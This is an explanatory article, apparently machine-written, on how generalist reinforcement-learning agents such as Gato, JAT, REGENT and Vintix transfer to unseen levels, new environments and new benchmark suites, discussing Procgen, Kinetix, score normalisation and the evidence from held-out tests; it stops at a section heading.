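# How generalist agents transfer to unseen levels and to new environment suites

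## What counts as an unseen level, environment or suite

A generalist agent is a single model trained to choose actions in many simulated environments, such as video games, robot arms and walking bodies. Researchers usually draw these environments from benchmark suites, which are families of environments that share a simulator and mostly the same format for what the agent sees and can do. For example, *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on 145 environments from four suites: Atari video games, robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, simulated bodies from MuJoCo, and BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written goals.

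Research papers often report how a generalist agent performs in "unseen" settings, but some of these are much further from its training than others. An unseen setting may be a new maze in a maze game the agent has practised, an unfamiliar game on a familiar console, or a flying robot when the agent has trained only on games.

### Environments and levels as decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R gives the reward for that step, and p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A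 policy π(a|s) is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

The agent often cannot see the state itself. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in its memory, while the player sees only the screen. A partially observable MDP models this by adding a set of observations O and a function φ that turns states into observations. Many papers on generalist agents call a screen image the "state."

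An MDP describes one level. To describe a family of levels, Kirk and colleagues use a contextual MDP, which they take from earlier work by Hallak and others. Each state has two parts, an underlying state s′ and a context c. The simulator draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of an episode, and c stays the same until the episode ends. The starting position, rewards, transitions and observations may depend on c, but the set of actions may not.

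In Procgen, a suite of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels, each game is its own contextual MDP, and c is the random seed that determines the level. In a physics simulator, c can be a quantity such as gravity or friction, as in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025). Testing on unseen levels then means training the agent on one set of contexts and measuring its return on another. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average returns on the two sets. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, so a small gap proves little by itself.

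### Three distances

The smallest change from training is a new maze in the same game. In Procgen's Maze, the player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese in a generated maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). A new seed changes the walls and can change the artwork, but the mouse still moves up, down, left or right, and the agent still receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

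A new Atari game is further from what the agent trained on, because only the console stays the same. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a screen of 160×210 pixels in 128 colours and 18 possible inputs, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button. Everything else, including the rules and scoring, comes from the cartridge. The effect of an input can also change between games. In Beam Rider, for example, pushing the joystick down does nothing.

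In the third case, an agent trained only on games has to control a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The policy in *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) takes 12 numbers as input (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation) and outputs four rotor speeds, with no screen images or button presses.

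| What can change | New Procgen maze | New Atari game | Quadrotor after games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Sometimes | Yes | Yes; there may be no picture at all |
| Layout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal | No, always the cheese | Yes | Yes, for example hovering or flying through gates |
| Dynamics | No | Yes | Yes, the physics of flight |
| Observation format | No | No | Yes, for example 12 numbers |
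| Action format | No | No | Yes, four continuous values |
| Control rate | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Episode length | Varies with the maze | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows, control rate and episode length, are easy to overlook. Control rate is how often the agent acts. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and the agent of Bellemare and colleagues chose an action every five frames, or 12 times a second. Many later experiments choose one every four frames, or about 15 times a second. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) describes the four-frame interval as common practice. In a quadrotor simulator such as *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), the user sets the control rate separately from the physics rate. Episode length can vary widely even within one suite. Sridhar and colleagues report that Space Invaders episodes are about ten times as long as Pong episodes.

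The contextual MDP fits the maze exactly. It fits Atari loosely if the cartridge counts as the context, because the console keeps the actions and screen format the same. It does not fit the quadrotor, which has different actions, because the set of actions is the one thing the definition holds fixed.

Environments in the same suite don't always share a format, though, so a new environment from a known suite can bring a new one. All Meta-World environments have observations of 39 numbers and actions of four. In MuJoCo, observations range from 4 to 376 numbers and actions from 1 to 17, because each environment has a different body, or embodiment. *Flightmare* (2020), another quadrotor simulator, has a task for normal flight with observations of 10 numbers and actions of four, and a task for flight with a dead motor with observations of 12 and actions of three.

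Sometimes an agent can't be tested in a new environment at all because it can't handle the environment's format. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a separate input and output network for each format in its training data. One of their held-out environments, in which a pair of simulated hands pass an object, matched none of those formats, so the agent could not run there and they recorded its score as 0.

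Inconsistent use of the word "task" adds to the confusion. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) follows common usage in calling a suite a "domain" and an environment a "task". But it also uses "task" for variants of the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated industrial process, that differ only in the value of one parameter. Kirk and colleagues would call these variants contexts, closer to a new maze than to a new game. A count of unseen tasks is of little use for judging how far an agent transfers unless readers also know how those tasks differ from the training tasks.

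### Why a failure on a new suite is hard to read

If an agent trained on games does no better than chance with the quadrotor, any one of several faults could be responsible. The agent may be unable to use a list of 12 numbers as input. Its outputs may be on the wrong scale for the motors, or it may have no information that the aim is to hover. It may also handle all of this and still react too slowly to control a body that is already falling.

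Changes can also interact. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in a combination absent from training. The policy may handle either change alone but fail when both occur together. If each of the eight rows in the table above could only change or stay the same, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The score on a new suite usually comes from just one of these, in which nearly all the rows change.

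Changing one thing at a time makes a drop in score easier to explain. In *Vintix*, Polubarov and colleagues made some held-out MuJoCo tests by raising or lowering gravity by 10 per cent or thickening the medium around the body. The body, the goal and the interface (the form of the observations and actions) stayed the same, so a lower score could be attributed to the changed dynamics.

*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* allows a similar test with a quadrotor. The agent observes the same drone through either a vector of 20 numbers or a small camera image, and controls it with either raw motor speeds or commands for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw rate. If an agent could fly the drone from the camera image but not from the vector, the observation format would be the likely cause, which a result on a new suite alone could not show.

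### How agents learn, and what they can learn from

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to raise the return. It needs no expert, but it may need a very large number of attempts. Behaviour cloning avoids these attempts by training the model on demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of an expert's observations and actions. The model learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. When actions come from a fixed set, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log π(a|s), which is small when the model gives the expert's action a high probability. For continuous actions such as motor speeds, it is the squared difference between the predicted and the expert action. Many generalist agents learn mainly by behaviour cloning, because recordings from very different environments can go into one training set.

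When an agent copies an expert, small errors add up. A slip can take the agent into a state that the expert never visited, where another slip is more likely. Sridhar and colleagues use a standard bound on the resulting loss. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε measure how far the agent's choices differ from the expert's. The agent's return then falls short of the expert's by at most min{H, H²ε}. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. With the same ε and H = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. This is one reason to include episode length among the things that can change.

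An agent's performance in a new level or environment also depends on what information it gets beforehand. At one extreme is zero-shot testing as Kirk and colleagues strictly define it, where the agent gets no training in the test levels and no data from them, although its policy may adapt within a single episode. They list providing a description of the new level as one way to relax this rule. An instruction is such a description, and every BabyAI environment includes one in the form of a sentence that states the goal.

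Demonstrations provide much more information, and the experimenter can put them in the model's input without changing its weights, which is called in-context adaptation. In *Vintix II*, the model receives up to 2,500 recorded steps from an expert, equal to 25 Meta-World episodes of 100 steps each. REGENT instead retrieves the recorded states most similar to the current one at every step and gives the model only those, with the expert's actions.

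An agent can also learn about a new environment from rewards. In the online tests of *Vintix II*, Polubarov and colleagues start the agent with an empty context, which then fills with the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. This is in-context reinforcement learning without an expert. The last option is fine-tuning, which continues to train the weights on data from the new environment. That data can include demonstrations, so a fair comparison between retrieval and fine-tuning gives both methods the same demonstrations.

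Instructions, demonstrations and rewards help with different changes. The instruction "Hover at one metre" gives the agent a goal but no information about how the motors respond. A demonstration is more powerful help because it shows the goal, the scale of sensible actions and some of the dynamics, but this also makes success with 25 demonstrations a weaker claim than success with none. Rewards arrive only after the agent has acted, so a drone that learns from them may crash many times before it succeeds. None of these would have helped in the hand-over environment, because the model could not take the observations as input.

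### Putting scores on one scale

Raw returns from different environments are not comparable, since one game may pay in single points and another in thousands. Most of the experiments on generalist agents therefore report a normalised return:

normalised return = (agent's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return)

Normalised return is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 1 for the expert. In Meta-World's assembly environment, Polubarov and colleagues report a random return of 45.1 and an expert return of 297.9. An agent with a raw return of 171.5 is halfway between the two, so its normalised return is 0.5. Scores can also go above 1 or below 0. The Vintix agent scored 1.04 on assembly, slightly better than the expert, and −0.04 on closing a box, slightly worse than random.

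An average normalised return of 0.5 can come from an arm that gets halfway in every episode or from one that succeeds fully in half of them. *Vintix* retrained several weak Meta-World experts, and a better expert lowers an agent's normalised return even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Procgen uses another scale. Cobbe and colleagues set zero at the score of a policy trained with its view of the game masked out, and one at an estimate of the best achievable score. For Maze at the hard setting, these scores are 4 and 10, so a normalized score of 0.5 means a raw score of 7, regardless of any particular expert's score. Papers also differ in how they average over environments. *Vintix II* reports interquartile means, which drop the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, so a few complete failures may not show up in the average.

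### The question left open in 2024

Sridhar and colleagues held out 12 environments from the Atari, Meta-World and MuJoCo suites and, in a separate experiment, five Procgen games. They assumed that the agent knows a new environment's state and action spaces in advance. Every held-out environment came from a suite that was also in the training data, a limit they acknowledged. They proposed that future work examine "what is needed for generalization to new suites", and suggested further robot-manipulation suites, quadrotors, driving simulators and biological simulations, such as one of type 1 diabetes.

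Some of those candidates are further from the training suites than others. A second manipulation suite may well have a similar arm and similar goals to Meta-World, while a simulated patient has neither. A suite also stops being new once an agent has trained on it. By April 2026 the training data of Polubarov and colleagues covered ten suites, including a driving simulator and one for heating and cooling buildings, so driving was no longer new to that agent. All 46 of its held-out tasks came from the same ten suites.

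## Unseen levels: Procgen and Kinetix

Agents often fail on new levels of a game they trained on, even though this is the smallest change from their training. The usual test is Procgen, a set of games in which a seed determines every detail of a level, including where and when objects appear. In CoinRun, where the player runs right to reach a coin, the seed sets the number of platform sections, the positions of the crates and the types of obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues believe that players can solve more than 99 per cent of the levels in each game.

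### The gap between training and test levels

Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, and testing on levels from the full range of seeds. They trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays a batch of episodes, then PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update.

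In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on a set of between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games, the score on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

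*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) includes the score of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels, a comparison most studies leave out. The table gives raw scores for five games after a fairly short run of 8 million steps on 200 easy levels.

| Game | Random play, new levels | Trained agent, training levels | Trained agent, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
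| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.11 | 22.89 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, about 1.5 points, but the Miner agent plays new levels far better than chance and the Heist agent does not. Heist is a maze with locked doors and coloured keys, where the agent scores 10 points for reaching the gem at the end and nothing otherwise. In longer runs of 25 million steps, Keshari's agents completed about 69 per cent of the Heist levels they had trained on and 30 per cent of new ones, compared with about 32 per cent for random play. Nearly everything the agents had learned about Heist applied only to the 200 training levels.

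An agent can get such a result by memorising levels. Procgen's games are deterministic, so the same button presses in the same level always have the same effect. An agent that recognises a level from its opening screen can repeat a route that worked before, without learning what keys and doors do. Cobbe and colleagues tested an extreme case by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

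### Why a fully visible level can still be uncertain

Memorisation is only part of the explanation. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can play its training levels perfectly, using a sensible rule, and still learn the wrong kind of policy for new levels.

The argument starts from the fact that the evidence from the training levels, D, is consistent with many different environments, M. These environments agree on the levels the agent has played and differ on the rest. In Bayesian terms, the agent should hold a probability distribution over these environments, P(M|D).

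In a new level, the agent acts in one of these possible environments without knowing which. Each episode draws one environment M from P(M|D) and keeps it to the end. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is what appears on the screen, but the agent observes only s. The problem is therefore a partially observable MDP, even if the screen shows every wall and object. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from a gap in the agent's knowledge.

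If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, the return J that a policy π can expect on test levels is exactly its return in this POMDP:

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], averaged over M drawn from P(M|D)

In an ordinary MDP, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so training on known levels gives an agent no reason to act any other way. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random.

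The difference appears even in a maze with a single junction, where the cheese is either left or right. A wrong turn leads back to the junction, and the episode ends after 20 wrong turns. The picture shows where the cheese is, but the agent has trained on only a few mazes and can't always read an unfamiliar picture correctly. In this maze, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the cheese being on the left.

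| Policy | Wrong turns if cheese is left | Wrong turns if cheese is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Left two times in three, at random | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Left first, then right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training produces the first kind of policy. After wrongly turning left at a junction, it returns, sees the same image and turns left again, repeating this until the episode ends. The second policy has no memory but never stays stuck for long. The third remembers what it has tried.

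The proportion of two in three comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the cheese is left and q the probability of turning left. Ignoring the 20-turn limit, which hardly matters here, the expected number of wrong turns is

p(1/q − 1) + (1 − p)(1/(1 − q) − 1)

This is smallest when q/(1 − q) = √(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8 the right-hand side is √4 = 2, so the agent should turn left twice as often as right. With p = 1 the formula gives q = 1, so an agent should not hedge in a maze it already knows. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for any number of options, the agent should choose each one in proportion to the square root of its probability of being correct.

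They tested a similar problem with photographs of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost a point for every wrong guess and could guess up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 images, it either named the item in a new image correctly on the first guess or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two variants did as well as this agent in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of labels from the most likely.

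PPO usually makes its policy a little random by adding a bonus for varied actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies with this general-purpose randomness can still perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. They also show that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a poor choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99 per cent of possible environments and loses 200 per step in the other 1 per cent. Always taking it is optimal in 99 per cent of environments, but loses about 1 point per step on average.

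Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm, LEEP, approximates the uncertainty P(M|D) with four policies, which they acknowledge is crude. Each policy trains on a different random resample of the training levels and is penalised for differing from a combined policy, which keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

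Keshari's experiments provide some evidence from real games that a deterministic policy can get stuck. He ran the same trained networks in two ways, either sampling each action from the network's probabilities or always taking the most probable action. On new levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, about half the score of random play. In Heist, the scores were 2.88 and 0.45. These gaps would be expected if a deterministic agent keeps repeating a failed move, although Keshari did not isolate the cause. He did test another explanation, that several Procgen buttons do the same thing and split the probability of a good move between them, but the deterministic policy still did poorly after he merged those buttons.

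The effect did not hold in FruitBot, where always taking the most probable action scored 25.79 on new levels and sampling scored 22.89. FruitBot scrolls forward past walls and fruit, so an agent can hardly return to the same spot and repeat itself, whereas in Miner and Heist it can do so indefinitely. These agents had also trained only briefly, so some of their randomness may reflect unfinished learning more than justified uncertainty.

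### Learning new levels from recordings

Many generalist agents learn from recorded play, whereas PPO agents play the training levels themselves. In 2024 it was unclear how well learning from recordings would transfer to new levels, because with most datasets of recorded play, agents were trained and tested in the same environment. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) built a test from Procgen in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using seeds 0 to 199 for training, 200 to 249 for tuning, and 250 upwards for testing. For each game, they recorded one million transitions from a fully trained PPO agent playing the training levels, each with an observation, an action and a reward.

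They compared PPO with six methods that learn only from such recordings:

- Behaviour cloning copies the recorded action for each observation.
- Two transformer methods predict actions from a stretch of recent history. One of them, Decision Transformer, also takes a target return as input.
- Three offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ, CQL and IQL, estimate the value of actions and steer the policy away from those that are rare or absent in the data.

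All six methods did worse than PPO on both training and new levels. Behaviour cloning, the simplest, did best. It stayed ahead on new levels when Mediratta and colleagues mixed in recordings from a weaker PPO agent with half the expert's score. This was unexpected, since offline reinforcement learning can pick out the better actions in imperfect data and usually beats behaviour cloning there. To rule out faulty code, they also trained and tested the methods on a single level. The offline methods then roughly matched PPO in most games, and with mixed data the reinforcement learning methods did at least as well as behaviour cloning.

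Mediratta and colleagues offer likely reasons for this ranking but did not test them separately. Offline reinforcement learning is designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, which is useful in a known level, but in a new level nearly everything is unfamiliar. Behaviour cloning has no such restriction and can act as the expert did in the most similar training state. PPO has a further advantage over all six methods because it collects its own data, including the results of its mistakes, so it encounters a wider range of states than a fully trained expert's recordings contain.

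They tested what kind of extra data helps. In one experiment, they kept the total at one million transitions and raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. The average is 5,000 transitions per level at 200 levels and about 100 at 10,000 levels. Scores on new levels rose clearly for every method tested, while training scores changed little. In the other experiment, they kept the 200 levels and raised the total from one million transitions to ten million. Scores rose slightly on both training and new levels, and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

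A hundred short recordings from different levels helped more than one long recording from a single level. Part of the gain may have come from better experts, however. For each number of levels, the researchers trained a new PPO expert on that many levels, so the experts that produced the more varied data had also trained on more levels.

Later work has tried to get variety without recording more levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in a game, and then trains the agent inside those predictions, concentrating on the situations the agent can learn most from. This beat the offline methods on new levels in each of seven Procgen games, though the baseline was low in some of them. Behaviour cloning scored 4.03 in Maze and 2.1 in Heist. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a policy that cannot see the screen scores 4 and 2 in those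 games at the hard setting, and more at the easy one. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) keeps offline reinforcement learning but changes its caution, or pessimism, arguing that the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount.

### Kinetix: generating the task as well as the level

In Procgen, a programmer wrote the rules of each game, and the seed fills in the details. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) went further and generated whole physics problems. Its scenes are two-dimensional and contain only circles, convex polygons, thrusters and joints, which can have motors. These parts can be combined into a walking robot, a pinball table, a lunar lander or a grasping arm.

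In every scene, the goal is to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. The agent gains 1 point for success, loses 1 for touching red, and gets a small extra reward for bringing green closer to blue. In the experiments, the agent could run each motor forwards, backwards or not at all, and switch each thruster on or off.

The observation is a set with one entry per part, and each entry gives properties such as position, velocity, mass and friction. A transformer processes the set without any fixed order, so the same network can handle scenes with different numbers of parts. When Matthews and colleagues replaced the set with one long list of numbers, the agent did significantly worse on new levels.

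A generator assembles training scenes at random, each with one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It discards scenes that are solved when the agent does nothing, but many of the rest are impossible. To find useful ones, the training method regularly tries the agent on 12,288 random scenes and keeps the 1,024 with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The value is 0 for a scene the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. On the largest scenes, an agent trained without this selection did worse on the test levels than random actions.

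The test set was 74 hand-designed levels in three sizes. After 5 billion steps of training on random scenes, with no practice on the test levels, the agent solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. It improved slowly and unevenly on the large levels.

In a separate test, Matthews and colleagues examined how well the agent controlled unfamiliar bodies. They placed the blue target out of reach at the top of the scene, so the best the agent could do was move the body directly underneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, and less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated bodies of three shapes each, the body's position still correlated positively with the target's, but more weakly.

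Training on random scenes also helped where zero-shot control failed. The general agent could not solve hard versions of two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, zero-shot, but it learned them with fine-tuning, while agents trained from scratch did not solve them consistently. In Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the target to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent reached it about 5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, which provided enough successes for it to learn from during fine-tuning. Such cases were rare, occurring on two of the 74 levels.

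Later work has improved on the 5-billion-step results. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that standard PPO runs in Kinetix stop improving before ten billion steps. They traced such plateaus to policy updates that are too large for the noisy data behind them. By running more than a million scenes in parallel, they made each update smaller and less noisy, and performance kept rising up to a trillion steps.

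### Where a level ends and an environment begins

Hopper and Walker are separate environments in MuJoCo, with different formats. In Kinetix, they are two arrangements of the same parts, which Matthews and colleagues call levels. The two bodies differ in much the same way in both simulators, but Kinetix has a common format and a generator that can produce either one. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, all of Kinetix can count as one contextual MDP in which the context is the scene.

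A new Kinetix level can therefore differ much more from the training levels than a new Procgen maze does, since the layout, the body and the way it moves may all be unfamiliar at once. But the laws of physics and the meaning of the colours never change, so the agent never has to work out a new kind of goal. Matthews and colleagues also note that the random generator could in principle have produced any of the 74 test levels. It would very rarely assemble something like a pinball table, though.

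The scores also don't reflect the work of converting tasks to the common format. The agent that learned to control the Kinetix Hopper could not take the original MuJoCo Hopper's observations as input, so someone first had to rebuild the task by hand from polygons and joints. For an agent that trains across several simulators, Kinetix is one more suite with its own format, and Polubarov and colleagues treat it as one of the ten suites in *Vintix II*.

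## One network for many suites: Gato, JAT and their successors

The Kinetix agent could use Hopper only after someone had rebuilt it from polygons and joints. An agent that trains on existing suites has to take them as they are, and their inputs can differ widely, from screen images to joint angles to written goals. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network from the AI company DeepMind that uses the same weights to play Atari, move simulated bodies, stack blocks with a real robot arm and caption photographs.

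Work of this kind can support two claims. The first is that a single network can act well in many suites, and the second is that training on many suites helps it learn a new one. Good scores in the training environments are not evidence for the second claim, because the network might have learned separate skills for each suite that are of no use elsewhere.

### Turning everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer that works like a language model. It receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues convert each kind of data by a fixed rule:

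- Text becomes integers from 0 to 31,999, one for each word or piece of a word.
- Images become squares of 16×16 pixels, in reading order. A small convolutional network turns each square into a vector.
- Button presses and other discrete values become integers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles, motor forces and other continuous values are first rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, if they don't already. Each value then goes into one of 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

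A motor command of 0.5, for example, falls three quarters of the way along the scale, in bin 768, so its token is 32,768. To act, the model outputs a token, which the software converts back into a number. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, which limits how finely Gato can control a motor.

Training is behaviour cloning on this sequence. For tokens s₁ to s_L, the loss is

−Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

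where m(l) is 1 if token l belongs to text or an expert's action, and 0 if it belongs to an image or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learns to predict what the expert did, but not what happened next.

Environments in the same suite can have identical formats, so an agent may not be able to tell from its observations which goal applies. Reed and colleagues therefore prepended part of another episode of the same task to a quarter of the training sequences. In testing, they prompted Gato with part of a successful demonstration.

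### One Atari step and one robot-arm step

At each step of an Atari game, the software divides the screen into square patches and adds them to the sequence, followed by a separator token. The network then gives a probability for each possible next token. The software samples one, converts it into a joystick position and sends it to the game. It then appends the new screen to the sequence and repeats the cycle.

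A step with the block-stacking arm takes many more tokens. Two cameras each supply a 128×128-pixel image, which is divided into 64 squares, for a total of 128. The joint angles and the position of the gripper add one token per number. After the separator, Gato samples five action tokens one at a time, four for velocities and one for opening or closing the gripper. The arm acts 20 times a second, so the network has 50 milliseconds for each step. Reed and colleagues kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

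The input window of 1,024 tokens holds fewer than eight of these steps, or less than 0.4 seconds of movement. Reed and colleagues extended it during testing with a memory that carries over earlier computations, but a full demonstration was still far too long to fit.

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduced JAT, a smaller model similar to Gato. The team released JAT's code, weights and training data, which DeepMind had not done for Gato. JAT uses two vectors per step, one for the observation and one for the action, however large the observation or action is.

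| | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| Atari screen | One token per 16×16 square | One vector for the whole image, resized to 84×84 |
| Robot-arm readings | One token per number | One vector for all the numbers and the latest reward |
| Button press | One token | One vector from a lookup table |
| Motor command | One token per number, chosen from 1,024 bins | One vector; the model outputs the numbers directly |
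| What it learns to predict | Text and actions | Text, actions and the next observation |

JAT appends the reward to each Meta-World observation of 39 numbers, then pads the list with zeros to 377 entries. A linear layer shared by every environment with continuous observations turns this list into a vector of 768 numbers. The transformer processes this vector, and an output layer for continuous values produces the action. For an Atari screen, a convolutional network produces the vector of 768 numbers instead, and a different output layer scores the possible buttons.

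JAT's attention covers 512 vectors, or 256 steps, enough for a whole Meta-World episode of 100 steps. Predicting the next observation, its other main change, also improved its play. *RoboCat* (2023), a robot-arm successor to Gato, benefited similarly from predicting the camera image five steps ahead. JAT later served as a baseline for REGENT.

Both designs give different suites a common format, but the values in it don't have a common meaning. The fifth number in JAT's padded list may be part of an object's position in Meta-World and the angle of a knee in MuJoCo. The shared layer can accept a list from a new suite if the list is short enough, but it won't have learned what any of the numbers stand for in that suite.

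### How well one network holds many suites

Gato's training set covered 604 tasks, 596 of them control tasks. The count includes several versions of some environments, such as simulated bodies that Gato controlled from joint readings in one version and from images in another. Gato's normalised return was above 0.5 in more than 450 tasks.

Sharing one network across suites lowered Gato's performance on Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it did so in 44 of 51 games. They suggest that the drop would be smaller for a larger Gato.

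More recent results with shared networks are also mixed. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one agent trained on 26 Atari games with 26 agents trained on one game each. The shared agent had a higher mean score but a lower median, so large gains in some games probably raised the mean. It also had a newer architecture than the single-game agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher mean came from sharing.

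### Gato's four held-out environments

To test whether this training helped with new environments, Reed and colleagues kept four environments out of Gato's training data. Each came from a suite that Gato otherwise trained on:

- Cartpole swing-up, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright.
- Meta-World's assembly environment.
- An apple-collecting environment in DM Lab, a suite of three-dimensional worlds seen in the first person.
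- Boxing, an Atari game.

Gato's developers would have preferred to adapt it to new environments by putting demonstrations in its input, but its context window was too short. Instead, they fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version on a limited number of demonstrations of each environment. They compared four starting points: pre-training on all the data, only on data from the same suite, on text and images without control data, and no pre-training.

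In cartpole and assembly, where the observations contain no images, pre-training on everything gave the best results, followed by pre-training on the same suite. In assembly the difference was small but consistent. Pre-training on text and images alone didn't help in cartpole and made results worse in assembly. In the apple environment, pre-training on DM Lab alone brought the score close to the maximum, which left little room for the other suites to improve it. Text and images did help there, possibly because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural.

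In Boxing, no form of pre-training helped, and the network that started from random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for anything to transfer. Pre-training on other Atari games alone didn't help either, so this explains the whole result only if Boxing also looks very different from those games. The researchers did not test the explanation, for instance by changing the game's colours or shapes, and one game is little evidence about Atari as a whole.

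Pre-training was much more useful when the robot arm stayed the same and only the goal changed. In all of Gato's stacking data, the arm puts a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

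### Five new Atari games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues had more success with new Atari games in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022). They trained one transformer on 41 games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Their recordings came from every stage of an agent's training, so much of the play was poor, and copying it directly would have produced similar results.

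Their model therefore predicts the return an episode is likely to reach before it predicts an action. During play, the software shifts this prediction towards high returns by sampling a return R according to

log P(R) + κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)

With κ = 10 and returns between −20 and 100, a return 12 points higher than another gets a bonus larger by 1, which multiplies its odds of being chosen over the other by about 2.7. The model then predicts an action that fits the chosen return. An impossible return stays unlikely because its log P(R) is very low. On the training games, the model's interquartile mean was 126 per cent of the human score, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings. Agents trained on single games did better.

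For each of five new games, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 1 per cent of the recorded play. They give this as 1 million steps in the main text and roughly 500,000 in an appendix. At 15 decisions a second, that is between 9 and 19 hours of play. Their model beat every other method in all five games, and larger versions adapted better.

The evidence that other games helped is less direct than this ranking suggests. The only agent Lee and colleagues trained from scratch on the 1 per cent used CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method. A pre-trained CQL agent beat it, which is a fair test of pre-training. But they did not train a decision transformer from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the pre-trained decision transformer's lead came from the 41 games and how much from the method. They also did not test zero-shot play, and all their games had the same screen format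 and 18 actions.

### Starting from a model of language and images

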